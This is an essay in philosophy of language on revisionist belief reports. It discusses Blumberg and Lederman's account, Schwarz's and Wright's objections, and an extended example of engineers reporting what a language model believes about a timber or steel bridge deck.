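Blumberg and Lederman use a second tennis case to argue that the speakers need not take *q* for granted. As before, Ann is six and Pete's view is about six-year-olds, but Jane and Jim now wrongly think that Ann is five and that Pete's view is about five-year-olds. Jane's report still seems true, although nobody in the conversation takes it for granted that Ann is six.

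There is another reason the information must be able to vary. Suppose the engineer doesn't know whether the Mill Lane deck is timber or steel. She can say, "The model might think the deck will rot. It depends what it's made of." If *q* were fixed as the claim that the deck is timber, "might" would be too weak, because she would already know that the model thinks the deck will rot; if it were fixed as the claim that the deck is steel, "might" would be too strong. Blumberg and Lederman's own example is about a doctor's views on diet and a patient whose friends don't know his blood type.

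The second account therefore replaces *q* with the true answer to a question that the conversation makes relevant, in this case what the Mill Lane deck is made of. We add "timber" to the model's beliefs in the possibilities where the deck is timber, and "steel" in those where it is steel. The engineer doesn't know what the deck is made of, so she doesn't know whether the model "thinks" that it will rot.

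Suppose the engineers think that the deck is timber, but it is really steel. Then the true answer leaves only *v*3 in the model's belief worlds, and the deck doesn't rot there. The report is therefore false, even if both engineers accept it. Wright (2020), in *Conceptually Permissive Attitudes*, develops and then criticises a rival theory that combines the believer's beliefs with whatever the speakers assume. As he first states it, the assumptions don't have to be true, so the two theories can disagree when the engineers are wrong about the deck.

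| The Mill Lane deck | What the engineers think | Adding the true answer | Adding the speakers' assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| untreated timber | It is untreated timber | true | true |
| steel | It is untreated timber | false | true |
| untreated timber | It is bamboo, and the model believes that bamboo decks rot by winter | true | false |

In the last row, which copies the second tennis case, the engineers' two mistakes cancel out. The middle row also seems to favour the true answer. If the engineer visited Mill Lane and found a steel deck, she would probably say she had been wrong about what the model thought, not that her report had been true until her visit.

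The effect of a false assumption therefore depends on who makes it. At the officer's bridge, the model itself believes T, that the deck is timber. "The model believes that the deck will rot" is a true report of a false belief, and we would fix the error by correcting the dossier. At Mill Lane, in the middle row, the engineer makes the false assumption, so her report is false. The model has made no mistake, and correcting its documents would not help.

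### When the fact contradicts what the model believes

Adding information in this way fails when the believer has already ruled that information out. In a third tennis case, Pete thinks that all six-year-olds can learn, but also that a boy called Jonny is the only six-year-old. Ann is not six in any world in *B*, so *B* ∩ *q* is empty. The report about Ann then comes out true, but so does every other report, including "Pete believes Ann is an extraterrestrial."

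Blumberg and Lederman's final account revises the beliefs instead of only adding to them:

"*S* believes *P*" is true if and only if Rev(*A*) ⊆ *p*.

*A* is the true answer to the relevant question, and Rev(*A*) is the set of worlds compatible with what *S* would believe after revising their beliefs to include *A*. On one simple version, Rev(*A*) contains the worlds in *B* where *A* is true, if there are any. If there are none, it contains the worlds where *A* is true that *S* finds most plausible. In Pete's case, these are ordinary worlds with more than one six-year-old, where Ann can learn tennis and comes from Earth.

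On the revised account, it also matters why someone holds a general belief. In *On revisionist reporting*, Schwarz imagines that Pete thinks every six-year-old can learn, but only because he thinks Jonny is the only six-year-old and is unusually strong. We then wouldn't say that Pete thinks Ann can learn. The account gives the same result, because if Pete found out that Ann is six, he would have no reason to think she is strong. Similarly, suppose the model believes that the officer's deck is the last untreated timber deck in the country and that it will rot because of a leaking drain. The model then believes that every untreated timber deck will rot, but the engineer can't use this to report a belief about Mill Lane, which has no such drain.

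We usually have to guess how a person's beliefs would change with new information. With a language model, a researcher can test this by adding "The Mill Lane deck is untreated timber" to a copy of the conversation and asking whether the deck will rot. If the model says it needs to know more about the drainage, R is probably not the unrestricted belief that the engineer took it to be.

### The verb "believe" and the state of the believer

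Blumberg and Lederman write *believe\** for the underlying mental state. *B* is the set of worlds compatible with what someone believes\*. Pete doesn't believe\* that Ann can learn tennis, and the model doesn't believe\* that the Mill Lane deck will rot. In these conversations, the ordinary verb "believe" expresses a different relation, which we get by revising what the subject believes\* with an answer to a question. If no extra information is relevant, "believe" and "believe\*" express the same relation, and Blumberg and Lederman allow that this may be the normal case.

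The difference matters if we test a report by asking the model. In a conversation that doesn't mention Mill Lane, the model would probably say it knows nothing about the bridge. That wouldn't refute the engineer's report, because the report depends only on the model's general belief and the fact about the deck. It wouldn't show that the model is bad at describing its own beliefs either. Pete would also deny having any view about Ann, and he would be right about what he believes\*.

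On the final account, someone can believe\* a claim even when it is false to say that they "believe" it. In a fourth tennis case, Pete thinks that only six-year-olds can learn in ten lessons and wrongly thinks that Ann is five. Jane can tell Jim that Pete believes Ann can learn. On this account, "Pete believes Ann cannot learn" is false in their conversation, even though Pete himself would say that she cannot.

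Blumberg and Lederman consider adding a clause that makes everything Pete believes\* reportable. "Pete believes Ann can learn" and "Pete believes Ann cannot learn" would then both be true, while "Pete believes Ann can and cannot learn" would be false. They prefer to keep the principle that anyone who believes two claims believes their conjunction, though they say the choice is hard to settle.

The account can give a strange result in the footbridge example. With the invented figures used for the edited schedules, the model gives closure a probability of 0.86 with the original dossier but only 0.1 on the supposition that the deck isn't timber. If two engineers who know that the deck is steel are discussing what to do about the bridge, the account could allow one of them to say, "The model thinks the bridge can stay open", even though the model has just advised closing it. In a reply to Schwarz,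 posted under his article, Blumberg and Lederman say that it is harder to find conversations in which we can report people as believing the opposite of what they believe\*, probably because of what revisionist reports are for. They seem right about how people talk, but the formula alone doesn't explain why such conversations are harder to find.

### What the reporter can't attribute

If Jane and Jim can add Ann's age to Pete's beliefs, it should follow that Pete believes Ann is six. But Jane can't say that, nor can she say, "Pete believes Ann is six and can learn to play tennis in ten lessons." Similarly, the engineer can't say that the model believes the Mill Lane deck is untreated timber, or that it believes the deck is untreated timber and will rot.

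Blumberg and Lederman explain this with a *non-redundancy condition*. No part of the reported claim may follow from the added information alone, unless the believer believes\* the whole claim. "The Mill Lane deck is untreated timber" follows from that information, so a report that attributes it to the model gives us no information about the model. "The deck will rot" follows only with R, which comes from the model. The condition fits the idea that the reports are shorthand for a believer's dispositions, because without it we could say that everyone on earth believes Ann is six.

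They treat the condition as a rule about when a report is appropriate, not about when it is true. Otherwise they would have to give up the principle that someone who believes *A* is *F*, and knows that anything *F* is *G*, also believes *A* is *G*. Suppose Pete knows that only mammals can learn tennis from lessons. If he believes that Ann can learn tennis this way, the principle implies that he also believes she is a mammal. "Pete believes Ann is a mammal" sounds wrong, but the principle can still hold if the report is inappropriate but not false.

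A list of the true reports of the model's beliefs in the engineers' conversation would therefore include "The model believes that the Mill Lane deck is untreated timber", which neither of them would say. The engineers would do better to list what the model believes\*.

### From "the longest deck" to "your deck"

Philosophers already knew a simpler way to report a belief about someone the believer can't name. In an example based on one by Ernest Sosa, a general says the shortest man should charge first. The soldiers know the shortest man is called Shorty, so they can say, "The general thinks Shorty should charge first." Philosophers call this step *exportation*. Blumberg and Lederman explain it as another revisionist report, which adds the answer to the question of who the shortest man is.

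Similarly, suppose the model writes that the county's longest timber deck needs inspecting first, and the engineer knows that this deck is at Mill Lane. The engineer can then tell the warden there, "The model thinks yours should be inspected first."

The relevant question can change within a day. In another of Sosa's cases, a man called Fiery secretly starts fires, and the town knows the unidentified culprit as the Metropolis Pyromaniac. After a police chief blames the Pyromaniac on television, an accomplice can congratulate Fiery's wife by saying that everyone knows Fiery set last night's fire. Later, the wife can reassure their son that no one knows Fiery did it. Blumberg and Lederman think both remarks are true, because the first combines what the town knows with the answer to who the Pyromaniac is, and the second doesn't.

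*Descriptivists* explain exportation without revising anybody's beliefs. In *Epistemic Counterparts 2*, Schwarz defends a version of this view on which "*S* believes that *x* is *F*" is true if *x* plays some suitable role and *S* believes that whatever plays that role is *F*. Being the shortest man is a suitable role for Shorty.

Ann is a problem for this view because Pete may have no way of singling her out. Blumberg and Holguín, in *Ultra-Liberal Attitude Reports*, consider whether he might think of her by her place in an ordering, for example as the 60-millionth tallest six-year-old, but he may not believe there are that many. Similarly, the model couldn't think of Mill Lane as having the 900th longest untreated timber deck if it isn't sure there are more than 500.

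Schwarz, in *Epistemic counterparts 7*, avoids the problem by starting from beliefs about groups. A detective knows almost nothing about a mountain village but believes the villagers are poor. We can tell any villager, "The detective thinks you are poor", because we distribute her belief about the group over its members. On this view, the model has a belief about untreated timber decks as a group, and we can report it as a belief about the deck at Mill Lane.

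Blumberg and Lederman reply with a case that involves no belief about every member of a group. A speaker tells Mary that some of his friends are in a race, and she predicts that one of them will win, without knowing which friends have entered. At the start of the race, his friends are all standing to his left, among other runners. He says that Mary thinks a person to his left will win. Schwarz admits that his theory can't straightforwardly handle this case. But the sentence sounds problematic to him, and his partner thought it couldn't be true in that situation. Blumberg and Lederman's informants accepted it. Nobody in the exchange reports a larger survey.

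Schwarz accepts that people sometimes make revisionist reports, but thinks they are rare and sound strange. In his example, riders cross the desert at 10 km/h towards an oasis that Jones estimated was about 40 km from the start. After three hours, one rider says, "Jones thinks it's one more hour", although Jones has no idea how far they have gone.

### How the speakers choose a question

Blumberg and Lederman admit they have no theory of which questions speakers can use, and Schwarz presses this point. Suppose the generals want the shortest man to go first. A sergeant who knows that Shorty is the shortest man tells a lieutenant that the generals want Shorty to go first, and the lieutenant tells Shorty without knowing how the generals picked him out. The relevant question must be who the shortest man is, but the lieutenant and Shorty may have no idea that it is. And if one general wants the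 shortest man to go first while another wants the oldest, "All the generals want Shorty to go first" seems to need a different question for each general.

Blumberg and Lederman reply that their account never required speakers to know the question. For the generals, we could combine the two questions into one, or let the question vary from person to person. Schwarz grants that this may work technically. But the account was attractive because it explained why people would want such a shorthand. It is less clear why people would care what someone's beliefs imply given the answer to a question they can't identify.

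Wright's detective stories raise a related difficulty. In one, Green believes that Mr Body was blackmailing every socialist guest, and the detectives know that Scarlet is a socialist. They can say that Green thinks Body was blackmailing Scarlet, although Green doesn't know her. If instead Green believes that Scarlet is a socialist and the detectives know that Body was blackmailing all the socialists, the same sentence is much harder to hear as true. The table adapts this and two more of Wright's cases to Mill Lane, with "Ford Road" as an invented second bridge. Its verdicts are carried over from Wright's judgments about the detectives.

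| The model believes | The engineers know | "The model thinks the Mill Lane deck will rot" |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated timber decks rot | The Mill Lane deck is untreated timber | sounds true |
| The Mill Lane deck is untreated timber | Untreated timber decks rot | sounds false |
| If a certain survey is right, the Mill Lane deck will rot | The survey is right | sounds false |
| Either the Mill Lane deck or the Ford Road deck will rot | The Ford Road deck won't rot | sounds false |

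In every row, the model's belief and the engineers' information together imply that the deck will rot, and neither does so alone. All four reports would therefore be true under Blumberg and Lederman's formula, given a suitable question. The shorthand story doesn't distinguish them either, because in each case a model that learned what the engineers know would conclude that the deck will rot. People's judgments about the last type vary. In one example, Pete says that only two horses have a chance, and we learn that one of them has had a tranquillizer. Some of Blumberg and Lederman's informants then accept "Pete thinks Tracer will win", where Tracer is the other horse.

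Revising beliefs can also produce false reports. Schwarz imagines that Pete thinks a certain man is happy and childless, and that children make everyone unhappy. If the man says that Pete believes the man's six-year-old daughter can learn tennis, we have to revise Pete's beliefs to include the daughter. Pete would then also count as believing that the man is unhappy, which he plainly doesn't believe.

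The engineers could face the same problem. Suppose the model thinks that the county's inspectors are careful and have removed every untreated deck. Learning about Mill Lane might lead it to think they are careless, but the engineer still can't say that the model believes the inspectors are careless. Blumberg and Lederman again reply that we rarely report people as believing the opposite of what they believe\*. But if this report and the earlier one belong to one conversation with one relevant question, their account needs a further restriction to allow the earlier report and exclude this one.

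### False but useful?

Perhaps revisionist reports aren't true. Blumberg and Holguín compare them with an example from Kripke. A child in a toy shop points to a plastic duck and asks whether it is a goose, and the parent says, "No, that's a duck." The answer is acceptable, but it doesn't show that some ducks are made of plastic. The engineer's report might likewise be strictly false but acceptable because it conveys something useful about R.

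Treating the report as true has surprising consequences. If R and the material of the deck are enough to make it true, then "The model thinks this deck will rot" seems equally true of every untreated timber deck. Blumberg and Holguín defend the parallel claim about Ann, arguing that she matters more than other six-year-olds only to the speakers, not to Pete. They also point out that someone who believes that Ann can learn tennis should believe that she exists, yet "Pete believes that Ann exists" sounds terrible.

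Blumberg and Lederman's non-redundancy condition can explain this last reaction. Ann's existence follows from her being six, so Pete's belief adds nothing to the report. The condition also helps with a case that Blumberg and Holguín use against a more general descriptivism, on which any suitable general belief can support a report. Pete surely believes that no brunettes are blonde, and Ann is a brunette, but we wouldn't say, "Pete believes Ann is not a blonde." If the added information is that Ann is a brunette, it already follows that she isn't blonde, so Pete's belief is again redundant.

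A reviewer of Blumberg and Lederman's paper suggested another argument that the reports are false. If Jim replied, "Really? But Pete doesn't even think Ann exists", Jane would take her remark back. Blumberg and Lederman answer that the soldiers would also take back their remark if someone objected that the general doesn't think Shorty is the shortest man, though philosophers widely accept that remark as true. So if taking a remark back shows that Jane's report is false, it shows the same about the soldiers' report. Blumberg and Holguín note a similar risk in rejecting only reports like Jane's, since it is hard to find a principled line between those and more familiar ones. Even if the reports are false, we still need to explain why Jane can say that Pete believes Ann can learn, but not that he believes she is six.

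In the Mill Lane bridge case, both sides agree that the model believes\* R and has no belief\* about this deck. They disagree about whether a report that the model "believes" something about the deck can still be true, and probing the model's internal activity wouldn't resolve that.

### Expecting the model to act on what it was never told

When we hear that someone believes something, we usually expect them to act on it. Wright notes that listeners adjust this expectation to the conversation. In one of his cases, Mrs. Peacock believes that every impressionist painting in a gallery is an original Renoir, and two detectives secretly know that those paintings, and no others, are forgeries. One detective can say to the other, "Mrs. Peacock believes that every forgery in the gallery is an original Renoir," and the other won't expect her to be able to point out the forgeries.

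Peacock would presumably give up her belief if she learned the secret, so we can't learn from the report what she would think if she had the detectives' information. Blumberg and Lederman could say that the report isn't revisionist and that "forgery" is only the speaker's description of the paintings. They say the same about a case that Schwarz takes from Andrea Bonomi, in which Swann wants to kill his wife's lover without knowing that the man is the chief of the army. But someone who hears only the sentence can't tell which kind of report it is.

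Suppose the minutes of a meeting record the engineer's remark as "The model believes that the Mill Lane deck will rot by winter." A manager who wasn't there reads this and assumes the model will include Mill Lane in the repair schedule it is drafting. But the model's context doesn't mention the bridge, so the model leaves it out. The report may have been true, and the engineer would have known to send the model the bridge's details first.

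The manager may also mistake the engineer's information for the model's. Suppose she thinks the Mill Lane deck is equally likely to be timber or steel. She takes the minutes to mean that the model has read a record of the deck, and she treats such a record as five times as likely if the deck is timber as if it is steel. Her probability for timber rises from 0.5 to 0.83. But there was no record, only the engineer's own view, which may have come from an old photograph. If the engineer then hears that the manager is fairly sure, the engineer may become more confident because of her own guess.

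The opposite mistake is possible with the officer's bridge. Suppose the engineer did say that the model thinks the bridge can stay open, meaning that it would think so if it knew the deck was steel. A reader might then let the model send notices to the public, and the model would announce a closure because it still has the faulty dossier.

A reader can check by asking, "Would the model believe that if it knew what the deck was made of?" Blumberg and Lederman observe that "He thinks she can play" is a bad answer to this kind of question about Pete, because the question draws attention to what he doesn't know. The engineer would have to answer that the model would, but that nobody has told it what the deck was made of.
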